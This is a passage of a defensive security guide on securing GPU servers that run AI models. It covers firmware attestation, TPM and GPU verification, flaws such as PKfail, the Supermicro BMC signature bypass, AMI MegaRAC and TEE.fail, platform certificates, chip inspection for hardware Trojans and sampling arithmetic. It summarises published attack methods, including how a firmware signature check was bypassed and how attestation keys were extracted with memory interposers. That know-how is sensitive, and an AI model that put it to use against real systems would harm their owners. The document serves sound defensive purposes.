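### Missing and wrong licences

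Even basic facts about a dataset are often missing or wrong. In the largest audit of licences, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. They found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and got more than half of the rest wrong, often listing a more permissive licence than the creator had chosen. The sites may have improved in the three years since, but most of the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated in 2026 still listed no dataset.

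Many of these errors probably arise when someone copies or combines datasets and uploads the result under a new name. The label on the hub then reflects what the uploader believed. The team should trace its dataset to the creator's page or paper, and do the same for each part of a combined dataset. If it can trace the data only to an anonymous upload, the team should record both the source and the licence as "unknown", regardless of the label.

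## Checking firmware and the state of a running machine

The team checked its packages, model and dataset with programs that hash files and compare the results. An intruder who controls the machine running such a program can make it report a match for any file. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove the intruder, because firmware starts first and can alter the system while it loads. Every check in the trusted zone therefore depends on the integrity of the firmware on the machine that ran it.

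### The firmware in a GPU server

A GPU server contains several small computers besides its main processor, and each has its own firmware:

| Firmware | Normal job | What an attacker could do by replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Main boot firmware (UEFI) | Starts the processor and loads the operating system | Change the operating system before any security software starts |
| Management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators restart and update the server remotely | Take over the server and survive a reinstallation |
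| GPU | Starts the GPU and controls its memory | Read or change weights and answers |
| Network card | Moves data between the network and memory | Copy or alter traffic |
| Drive | Stores files and returns them on request | Return a different file from the one the team hashed |

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is probably the most attractive target. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) explains that the BMC runs independently of the main processor and works even while the server is off. Censys' *CISA Warning Issued for AMI MegaRAC SPx* (2025) adds that it has full access to the server's resources but is outside the operating system's control.

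### Signed boot and measured boot

In signed boot, which PC makers call Secure Boot, each stage verifies the next stage's signature and starts it only if the signer is on an approved list. This stops bad code immediately and without outside help. But like other signature checks, it accepts old releases with known flaws unless the firmware blocks a return to earlier versions.

Measured boot records the hash of each piece of code without blocking any of it, so that someone else can find out later what ran. The team needs signed boot to keep out most bad code, and measured boot to detect when signed boot has failed.

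An attacker who controls a later stage must not be able to rewrite the record. Servers usually keep it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or a function built into the processor. Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only combine a new hash with the value already there:

```
R1 = H(R0 || H(stage 1))
R2 = H(R1 || H(stage 2))
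```

H is the hash function, || joins two values end to end, and R0 is the starting value, usually all zeros. In a simple example, stage 1 is the boot firmware and stage 2 is the program that loads the operating system. Fixed code measures stage 1 before starting it, so if an attacker has altered stage 1, R1 is already wrong by the time the altered code runs. The altered code could record a false hash for stage 2, but to get from the wrong R1 to the usual R2, it would have to find a second input that hashes to R2, which is infeasible in practice.

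You can't tell from R2 alone which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual hashes. Anyone with the log can recalculate the chain, and if somebody has edited the log, the result won't match the register.

The record covers only start-up, so an intruder who later exploits a bug in genuine software leaves every measurement unchanged. The record also covers only what the designers chose to measure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes one example, an attack called BadAML. A host passes each virtual machine a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and contain small programs that the virtual machine runs. A malicious host can use these programs to read and change the virtual machine's protected memory. At the time of the review, Google's cloud published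 no signed reference values for the tables, so customers had nothing to compare them with.

### Remote attestation step by step

Because a compromised server can misreport its own state, remote attestation has the server's root of trust sign the report:

1. A verifier on another machine sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The server's root of trust signs the nonce together with the measurements.
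3. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the chip maker, and makes sure that the maker hasn't revoked any of them.
4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier, healthy start.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good hashes.
6. It applies the team's policy. A server that passes might receive the key that decrypts the model, while one that fails stays off the internal network until somebody has examined it.

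Withholding a key works better than raising an alert, because nobody has to react in time.

In step 2, the TPM signs measurements of the software that the main processor started, so a flaw in the TPM can undermine everything that follows. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* described a bug in sample code from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. An intruder with administrator rights could obtain a credential for a fake attestation key and use the key to sign false measurements. AMD's list of affected products includes the EPYC 4004 and 4005 server processors but not the larger EPYC models common in GPU servers. Manufacturers received corrected firmware for both series on 31 May. A separate TPM chip built on the same sample code could also have the bug, so the team should ask its server manufacturer whether its TPM chips are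 affected.

GPUs, network cards and drives need their own way to sign. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) gives a chip an identity that depends on its firmware. The chip holds a unique secret, and at start-up it derives a signing key from that secret and the firmware's hash. If someone replaces the firmware, the chip derives a different key and can no longer sign with the original one.

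The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard way to request a device's certificates and signed measurements. A server can use it to query its GPU, network card and drives in the same way, even if they come from different manufacturers.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their chips. It records measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, derives a DICE identity, and can sign the chip's SPDM responses. One reason to put it inside the chip, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, is that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can defeat a separate security chip by attaching a device to the wires between it and the memory that stores the firmware.

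The specification doesn't cover attacks that open the chip's package. It also leaves the manufacturer responsible for installing the secret safely, and the buyer can't check whether the manufacturer did so.

CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the hardware design on 15 October 2025, adding protection against future quantum computers and key management for self-encrypting drives. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced talks about version 2.2 but gave no release date, so 2.1 seems to be the current version.

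It is harder to find out which products contain Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. But ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* found that no vendor had yet announced a specific product line, and forecast faster progress in 2026. Axiado claims that its server control chip includes Caliptra and works with two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. NVIDIA helps govern the project, but that doesn't show that any particular NVIDIA GPU contains Caliptra. A buyer should ask which version, if any, is in the exact chip on offer.

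### How a verifier checks an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 can run in a confidential mode that supports attestation. The driver runs in a protected virtual machine and opens an encrypted SPDM connection to the GPU. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The report's certificate chain leads to NVIDIA, which also publishes signed reference values for each version of the firmware and driver. The team can run NVIDIA's open-source verifier itself or send the report to NVIDIA's online service, which returns a signed result. If the team runs the verifier locally, it doesn't have to trust the online service, although the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

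A valid report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU has approved firmware and the expected settings. It doesn't show which model is running, and by itself it doesn't show which server the GPU is in. The verifier relies on the processor's TEE to link the GPU to the server, because the attested software in the virtual machine connects to the GPU. Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers broke this link in 2025 by using a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can forward it to the other computer and return the response.

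### PKfail: test keys in finished products

Signed boot on a PC or server depends on the Platform Key, a master key whose holder can change the lists of approved and forbidden signers. American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies boot firmware to many computer makers. *PKfail*, by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that hundreds of products contained a test key that AMI generated, probably because it came with the sample firmware and the makers never replaced it. TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive* notes that some of the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST" and that a Platform Key had leaked on GitHub in 2022. Anyone with the private half of such a key could approve malicious boot code on every machine that used it.

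Binarly published its findings in July 2024. Candid.Technology reports that they covered 22 untrusted keys and almost 900 devices, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. The affected makers included Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro. People then submitted 10,095 firmware images to Binarly's free detection tool, and CCStartup reports that 791 of them, or 8%, contained test keys. Owners who suspected a problem were more likely to submit an image, so these images aren't a random sample.

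Key handling failed here, because the firmware verified signatures correctly but against a key that outsiders could obtain. The team can read the Platform Key's certificate on each new server before admitting it. Measured boot normally also records the key, so a verifier can search a whole fleet for it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends a firmware update and points to a tool that replaces the test key.

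### Supermicro: a signature over the wrong part of the file

Supermicro's baseboard management controllers (BMCs) verify a signature before installing new firmware, but Binarly's researchers bypassed this check without compromising the signing keys. Each firmware image contains a table that lists the regions the signature covers, and the BMC relied on that table before verifying it. The researchers moved the genuine content to unused space in the image, edited the table to point there, and put their own code where the BMC would run it. The BMC then hashed the genuine content, found the signature valid, and installed the malicious image.

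Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes between January 2025 and January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how Binarly got around the earlier ones, in one case by declaring a region just one byte long to satisfy a new check. He tested two boards, though a wide range of Supermicro products use the same methods:

| Board | Original flawed firmware | Fixes that Binarly bypassed | Version that fixed the problem |
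|---|---|---|---|
| X12STW-F | 01.05.15 | 01.06.17 and 01.07.09 | 01.08.08 |
| X13SEM-F | 01.03.47 | 01.05.02 | 01.06.10 |

GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), a vulnerability record for the X12 board, classifies the flaw as a verification failure and lists no known exploitation. Ivanov considers the problem fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro still used the same signing keys, and the new check on the X13 board runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controls the BMC might bypass it.

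Ivanov also recommends comparing the hash of the whole downloaded image with the one Supermicro publishes. This check would have caught the forged images, but it protects only against an administrator installing one by mistake. An attacker who can log in to the BMC can upload a forged image and skip the check.

### AMI MegaRAC: genuine firmware with a broken login

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's software for BMCs, that let a remote attacker bypass the login. Censys gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the maximum. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025) lists three products confirmed to be affected: the HPE Cray XD670, a server built for eight GPUs; the Asus RS720A-E11-RS24U; and a product from ASRockRack. AMI released patches on 11 March, but server makers had to adapt them, and installing them meant taking servers out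 of service.

CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw on that list.

The login check failed in genuine firmware with a valid signature, although firmware signing, key handling and signature verification all worked. A verifier that compared the BMC's measurement with AMI's original value would have accepted the vulnerable server. The team therefore has to delete the reference values of vulnerable versions from its list so that unpatched servers fail verification. It should also keep BMCs on a separate network that only administrators can reach, to limit attacks on flaws nobody has reported yet.

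### The 2025 physical attacks on TEEs

A TEE encrypts a program's memory, but on current server processors the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted value. Chuang and colleagues exploited this by putting an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. They recorded the encrypted traffic, built a dictionary of encrypted values, and looked up the ones that appeared while the processor was signing an attestation. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

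The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as physical access to the server. Earlier estimates had put the equipment cost at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand parts and used tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack followed two others that used interposers:

| Attack | Memory type | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Reads encrypted traffic | Forged Intel SGX attestations |
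| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Reading and writing memory protected by Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Reads encrypted traffic | Forged SGX and TDX attestations; keys stolen from a program protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX and TDX are Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs), and SEV-SNP is AMD's. According to the review by Ritual's employee, the WireTap attack takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail takes about 15.

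With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software on any processor, and verifiers gave it Intel's highest status, "UpToDate". They used this to pass Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation checks while running a programming tool and a language model's chat interface without any protection. Someone sending confidential prompts to the chat interface would have had no way to tell that it was unprotected.

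The chip makers consider such attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but says the research doesn't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. The researchers told NVIDIA about their findings in June 2025, and Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA was preparing a public statement.

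This position is consistent with the makers' written threat models. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes the makers' main assurance as protection even when the operating system's kernel is completely compromised. The interposer attacks don't disprove that for an intruder with only network access. But many customers use TEEs to avoid having to trust the machine's operator, who can open the case.

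There has been no hardware fix, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Some services now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list.

Intel is working on a more general version of this idea, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney describe in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (2026). A cloud provider signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier checks that the machine's identifier in that statement matches the one in the attestation. The proposal is still an Internet-Draft, last revised on 23 July 2026. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first tool that can extract the identifiers but can't yet create the signed statements.

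An ownership statement can go out of date when a machine changes owners. Statements from Intel's generator are valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. According to the Ritual employee's review, resetting the machine's TEE gives the machine a new identifier, which makes old statements useless. A seller should reset the TEE before handing over a server.

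### When the machine's owner is the adversary

What a valid attestation is worth depends on who can touch the machine:

| Who holds the machine | What a valid attestation is worth |
|---|---|
| The team, in a locked room | Good evidence that no remote intruder has changed the measured software |
| A large cloud provider | The same, if the team trusts the provider's staff and buildings |
| A contractor or an unknown host | Little against the holder, who could have forged it |

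Having a contractor fine-tune the model in a TEE is therefore not enough if the machine is in the contractor's own office, because a dishonest contractor could extract the key and sign a false account of the training. The contractor would need to spend the $1,000 only once, since the same key can be used to vouch for many unprotected machines. The team could instead rent a machine from a cloud provider and give the contractor access to it, or let the contractor use its own machine and also replay the training.

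A cloud machine's attestation may not show where the machine is. The Ritual employee found that Google's attestation for ordinary Intel TDX machines confirmed the processor and firmware but didn't show that the machine was in a Google data centre. Microsoft Azure's included a certificate showing that the machine was in Azure, but the hardware measurement covered Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's system. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro system itself, so they are simple to verify, but the customer has to trust Amazon alone. The employee also expected Google to add some kind of link to its own hardware, so a customer should check whether it has.

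If the team mainly wants correct results, it can run the same job with two unrelated operators and compare the outputs. To go undetected, both operators would have to cheat in the same way. But adding a second operator increases the risk of a leak, because either one could expose the data.

### Independent firmware reviews

Attestation can confirm that a device runs the firmware its maker released, but the MegaRAC case shows that such firmware can still be unsafe. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for data-centre hardware, started S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023 to have outside experts examine firmware. OCP approves the reviewers, who publish short reports that identify the examined firmware by its hash. A buyer can check that hash against the firmware on a device, but a later version needs a new review.

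S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. A report documents what the reviewer found, and buyers have to decide whether that is good enough. OCP filled part of this gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's review service, gives examples:

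| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Firmware | Signatures that resist quantum computers, and no return to older versions |
| Attestation | Measurements by a root of trust, available through SPDM 1.5 or later |
| Servers | A dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra |
| Memory | Hardware encryption, and protected settings on each memory module |
| Drives | Support for the Opal encryption standard |

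Some of these requirements address known attacks. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes how altered settings on a memory module could make it appear larger than it is and let an attacker overwrite protected memory. Write-protecting those settings makes this attack harder. But requiring memory encryption wouldn't stop TEE.fail, because the processors in that attack already encrypted their memory.

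Few devices can meet the whole list today. In August 2026, CHIPS Alliance was still describing a feature its members hoped to see in SPDM 1.5, which suggests the version wasn't final. When a device misses a requirement, the S.A.F.E. reviewer explains whether it is still secure, so a buyer has to read the report. For the team, S.O.L.I.D. is most useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier before ordering.

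### The shortage of reference values

To interpret a signed measurement, the team needs to know what its value should be. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs. Intel has drafted a common format for its own products' reference values in IETF's *Intel profile* (2025). Many manufacturers of BMCs, network cards and drives publish little that a verifier can use, so the team marked its BMC's firmware hash "unknown" in the bill of materials.

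Even a published hash may cover too many programs for a verifier to tell which one changed. BMC firmware, for example, ships as a single signed image, so if a manufacturer changes one program inside it, the hash of the whole image changes. In a talk CHIPS Alliance lists for October 2026, speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense propose measuring each package separately and publishing the values in a transparency log.

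Customers also learn less from a measurement that only the firmware's maker can explain. Google signs the measurements of its virtual machine firmware but, according to the Ritual employee, doesn't publish the source code. A customer can confirm that Google released the firmware but can't rebuild it to find out what it does.

If the team has no reference values, it can create its own by updating each server with firmware from the manufacturer's website, restarting it, and recording the measurements. If one of eight identical servers gives a different value, somebody should find out why before that server joins the network. The team has to record new values after every planned update, or its administrators will get used to ignoring mismatches. These values can reveal later changes and machines that differ from the rest, but they would not reveal a hidden alteration that was present in all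 eight servers on arrival and survived the update, because the measurements would agree.

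## Checking chips and boards on arrival

Firmware measurements can't reveal an extra chip that takes no part in start-up, or a change that all eight of the team's new servers share. To check the hardware itself, the team needs to know which parts the manufacturer put into each server, who handled it on the way, and which parts it contained on arrival.

### The parts list from the factory

A platform certificate is a signed list of one machine's parts. The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which released version 2.1 on 27 January 2026. The certificate can give each part's maker, model and serial number, and it identifies a root of trust inside the machine, usually the TPM. Without that link, someone could copy a genuine server's certificate and ship it with a different server.

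Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, tried this out on laptops and servers. Their guide is Special Publication 1800-34 from NIST, the US standards institute, and Dell, HPE, Intel and Seagate contributed the server hardware. The work at the factory has three steps:

1. After assembly, a program reads the server's parts and their serial numbers.
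2. The program ties this list to an identity in the TPM or, on the Dell server, to a key in the management controller.
3. The manufacturer signs the result and stores it on the machine or on a download site.

Intel supplies a second file with batch numbers and sourcing information for the parts. If a batch later turns out to be bad, a buyer who has kept these files can find the affected machines.

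### Resellers, custody records and seals

A server may pass through a distributor, a reseller, an integrator and several freight companies on its way to the rack. The team can shorten this chain by buying from the manufacturer or from a reseller on the manufacturer's list of authorised partners. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment through multiple companies and online shops. According to the US Justice Department, the business took in over $100 million, and its products were typically older or cheaper devices that counterfeiters had altered to look like new, expensive ones. Buying from an authorised reseller makes this kind of fraud much less likely, though the reseller can still receive bad stock.

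A custody record lists who held the crate, where and when, with a signature at each handover. A gap shows the team which stretch of the journey to investigate, but a dishonest haulier can sign a record with no gaps. Trusted Computing Group's *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024) outlines a digital counterpart, in which the reseller and the integrator each add a certificate to the manufacturer's. The buyer can then see which company changed the machine, if each company reports its changes honestly.

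Numbered seals help only if the team knows which seals to expect. The manufacturer should send the seal numbers and photographs separately from the shipment, and somebody should check the delivered seals against them before opening the crate. A broken seal is a good reason to quarantine a server, but an intact one is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. An internal NSA article from 2010, which journalists published in 2014, described how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, opened the boxes, installed implants and sent the equipment on to the customers who had ordered it.

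A sensor inside the case is harder to restore after tampering than a strip of tape. Some HP laptops in the NIST project record cover removal and can lock themselves when it happens. Many servers have a similar switch, so the team should ask whether it records openings while the server has no power.

### The comparison on delivery

The check on arrival starts with an untrusted machine, so Diamond and colleagues advise keeping it on a quarantine network until it passes. The steps are:

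1. Get the platform certificate. The Dell and HPE servers hold their own, while an administrator downloads Intel's by entering the machine's serial number.
2. Verify the signature back to the manufacturer's root certificate, which should come directly from the manufacturer.
3. Make the machine prove that it holds the private key belonging to the identity in the certificate.
4. Scan the parts and compare them with the list.
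5. Enter the machine and its parts in the inventory.

Dell's tool runs without an internet connection. If the signature or the proof in step 3 fails, the tool stops before comparing any parts. Otherwise it reports each missing or swapped part as a mismatch and records the expected and detected values. In most of the NIST demonstrations, the administrator started the server over the network from the organisation's own copy of an operating system. The team should do the same, because an operating system that arrived with the server could falsify the scan.

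A match proves more for some parts than for others. A memory module normally reports only its maker and serial number, and a counterfeiter can copy both. The Seagate drives gave stronger evidence, because each holds its own key and used it to sign a fresh challenge from the server. They also signed hashes of their firmware, although the project had to get the expected values from Seagate privately.

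The scan covers only parts that report their presence, such as processors, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network cards. A chip soldered to the board but not connected as a normal device won't appear. GPUs can appear, since the certificate format has a category for devices on PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. GPUs are the most expensive parts in the server, so the team should confirm before ordering that the manufacturer lists them.

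The NIST tests also didn't include a serious attempt at deception. To simulate a swapped part, the project team gave Intel's tool the file for a different machine, and in another test they changed a virtual machine's hardware settings. The tools detected both mismatches. Diamond and colleagues state that their evaluation was not a red-team exercise and that some of the software was only a prototype. Their results show that the comparison catches honest mistakes and careless substitutions, but not how well it works against somebody who clones a part's identity.

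### When someone has replaced a part

If a technician replaces a failed memory module, the server no longer matches its certificate. The Trusted Computing Group handles this with a delta certificate, which lists the changes since the original. The machine's owner usually issues it, and later ones build on it. Dell instead had its own technicians create a new list, which Dell then signed. Intel's customers uploaded the new configuration and received new files.

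Anybody can issue a delta certificate, so the team needs a policy on whose to accept. Otherwise, an administrator could hide a mismatch by certifying whatever is in the machine. For repairs, it is safer to run the comparison before opening the server, record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and repeat the comparison afterwards. If the only difference is the expected one, a second person can sign the delta certificate. If a server arrives from the factory with a mismatch, the manufacturer should explain it in writing before anybody certifies the change.

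### Counterfeits, added parts and altered chips

Sellers of counterfeit or relabelled parts usually want to charge for a better chip than the one in the package, and adding a backdoor would increase their costs and risk. Even without a backdoor, counterfeits can weaken security. For *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit network switches that had stopped working after a software update. It found no backdoor, but the counterfeiters had altered the hardware to bypass Cisco's check on the software.

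An added component, or implant, is a part that isn't in the board's design, such as a small chip on the wires between the management controller and its memory. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuits inside a chip, which may look perfectly normal from outside. These problems need different inspections:

| Inspection | What it can find | Main cost | Destroys the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
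| Visual comparison with a genuine board | Reprinted labels, signs of resoldering, visible extra parts | Staff time and a genuine board | No |
| Electrical and performance tests | Slower chips sold as faster ones, missing memory, some poor copies | Test equipment and a few hours per server | No |
| X-ray of the board | Parts under other parts or between layers; a wrong chip inside a package | A laboratory and a genuine board | Normally no |
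| Opening the chip's package | A chip whose internal markings contradict its label | A laboratory and the chip | Yes |
| Electron microscopy with the design files | Changed circuits inside the chip | A specialised laboratory, long hours of work and the design | Yes |
| X-ray at a particle accelerator | Circuits inside the chip, in principle | Access to the accelerator | No |

The team can start checking for counterfeits with an inexpensive test, running a standard workload on each GPU and comparing its speed, memory and power use with those of a known genuine one. A relabelled chip passes only if it performs like the expensive model it is sold as, which leaves little reason for the fraud.

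*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine electrical tests and power measurements because they are cheap and leave the chip intact. These tests are much weaker against a Trojan, because an attacker can make it wait for a trigger so rare that no realistic test would set it off.

### The disputed claims about Supermicro boards

The best-known report of implants remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had placed tiny chips on Supermicro server boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied mainly on unnamed officials and company insiders. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials.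 Supermicro hired an outside firm, which examined samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

Such an implant is technically possible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of tools to hide a small chip on the board of a Cisco firewall, and gained remote access through it. That doesn't show whether anybody did the same to Supermicro's customers. An attacker may also have little need for an implant when flaws in the management controller's firmware, like those Binarly found, give similar control without anybody touching the board.

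### "Red Team vs. Blue Team": looking for changes inside a chip

The most informative public test of chip inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner and colleagues. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the method. The researchers had four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and their original design files. They couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files. The others had to find every place where a chip differed from its file, without knowing what to look for.

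The inspection went as follows:

1. Use chemicals and mechanical polishing to expose the lowest layers of the chip.
2. Take several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope.
3. Align the pictures precisely with the design file.
4. Have a program compare each standard cell with the one in the file. Standard cells are the small ready-made blocks from which designers build a chip's logic.
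5. Have a person examine the cells that the program flags.

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust could hide a row of cells. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

In March 2026 Dorschel and colleagues tried a new method on the same pictures. It locates the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and compares their positions with the average pattern for each type of cell. They reported results for the 24 changes that swapped one standard cell for another:

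| Generation | Changes | Missed in 2023 | Missed by the new method | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 |

The new method missed none of these changes. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms in three of the four generations, but their table shows a reduction in only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, bright spots in the pictures looked like vias and caused thousands of false alarms. The researchers suggest using the old and new methods together, because the two tend to fail on different pictures.

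Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had hoped machine learning would find the missing changes, but the new method uses conventional image analysis. Learned detectors also have a practical problem because they need large amounts of training data (*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, 2026).

### Swaps that the microscope can't show

The new method's perfect score offers only limited reassurance, because the changes in the 2023 test didn't target the most similar cells. Dorschel and colleagues searched all four sets of standard cells for pairs that do different things but have the same via pattern. They found five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 90, one at 40 and none at 65, although some pairs at 65 had very similar patterns. Almost all the most similar pairs were inversions, in which one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

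The researchers altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what an attacker could do by swapping cells. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, gave every program full privileges, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They never manufactured the altered chip, but their pictures of the same cells on real chips suggest that the inspection would have missed the swaps.

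A sharper microscope would help only partly, because some cells look alike. The best defence is to design the chip without those cells. At 28 nanometres, excluding nine types of cell made the design 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Two limits matter more for a GPU buyer. The first is feature size. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs are made with processes the industry calls 4-nanometre, several generations beyond the chip with the smallest features in these tests. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they had only one 28-nanometre chip to study.

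The other is the need for a trusted design file. Both studies assume that the design was clean when it left the designer, so their methods can't detect a Trojan that came from a dishonest employee, a compromised design program or a circuit block bought from somebody else. A buyer also doesn't have NVIDIA's design files. It could compare several GPUs with one another, but they will all contain the change if it is in the masks, the stencils the factory uses to print every chip. Realistically, only the chip's designer, or a government with the designer's cooperation, can do this inspection.

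### How many boards to inspect

Suppose a larger buyer receives 500 boards, 5 of which somebody has altered, and inspects 225 at random. To find the chance of missing all five, take the altered boards one at a time. The first escapes if it is among the 275 boards that nobody inspects, which has a probability of 275/500. If it does, the second has to be among the remaining 274 uninspected boards out of 499, and so on:

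```
(275/500) × (274/499) × (273/498) × (272/497) × (271/496) ≈ 0.0495
```

The chance of including at least one altered board is therefore about 95%. For N boards of which D are altered, and a sample of n, the general rule is:

```
chance of including at least one = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b boards from a. The rule gives these sample sizes for a 95% chance with 500 boards:

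| Altered boards | Boards to inspect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 2 | 388 |
| 1 | 475 |

Sampling works well against a careless counterfeiter who fills a tenth of the order with fakes, but if an attacker alters only one board, the buyer has to inspect almost all of them to be confident of finding it. If inspection destroys the boards and each costs $20,000, a sample of 225 costs $4.5 million, plus laboratory fees. If 5 boards in a delivery of 500 are altered, a sample of 225 finds 2.25 of them on average, so even after finding some, the buyer has to treat the rest of the delivery as suspect.

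The calculation also assumes that inspection detects every altered board in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one with 225 boards falls from 95% to about 72%, and the buyer would need to inspect about 450 to restore it to 95%. If inspection can't detect the change at all, as with the matching cells, a larger sample doesn't help.

The buyer has to pick the sample after delivery, because a supplier who knows which boards will be inspected can make sure those are clean. The number to inspect depends on how the tampering happened. Someone who intercepts crates alters only a few boards, so the buyer has to inspect many to find one, which is expensive. If someone changed the masks at the chip factory, every chip made from them has the same flaw, and careful examination of one chip could be enough. Destroying a few chips is therefore reasonable for a chip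 designer, which has the design files to compare them with, but much less so for a buyer without those files.

### What to do without inspecting silicon

The team can't examine the circuits in its GPUs, but it can make an attack on them harder to aim and less useful.

**Buying without revealing the end use** makes the team's servers harder to target, because an attacker has to know which machines to alter. If the team buys standard models from an authorised reseller's ordinary stock and doesn't say what they are for, the attacker has to alter many machines to reach the right one. That makes discovery more likely, as the sampling table shows. Platform certificates suit this approach because Diamond and colleagues designed the delivery check for machines that arrive through channels the buyer can't verify. However, the team may lose custom configurations and some support, and sellers of restricted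 GPUs may have to ask who will use them.

**Using more than one supplier** can do harm if the team does it carelessly. If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of delivering a compromised server, buying from two raises the chance of getting at least one compromised server from 5% to almost 10%, but the chance that both deliver one is only 0.25%. Diversifying helps when the team keeps the two groups of servers apart, or runs important jobs on both and compares the results. Two brands of server with the same GPU and the same management controller aren't independent.

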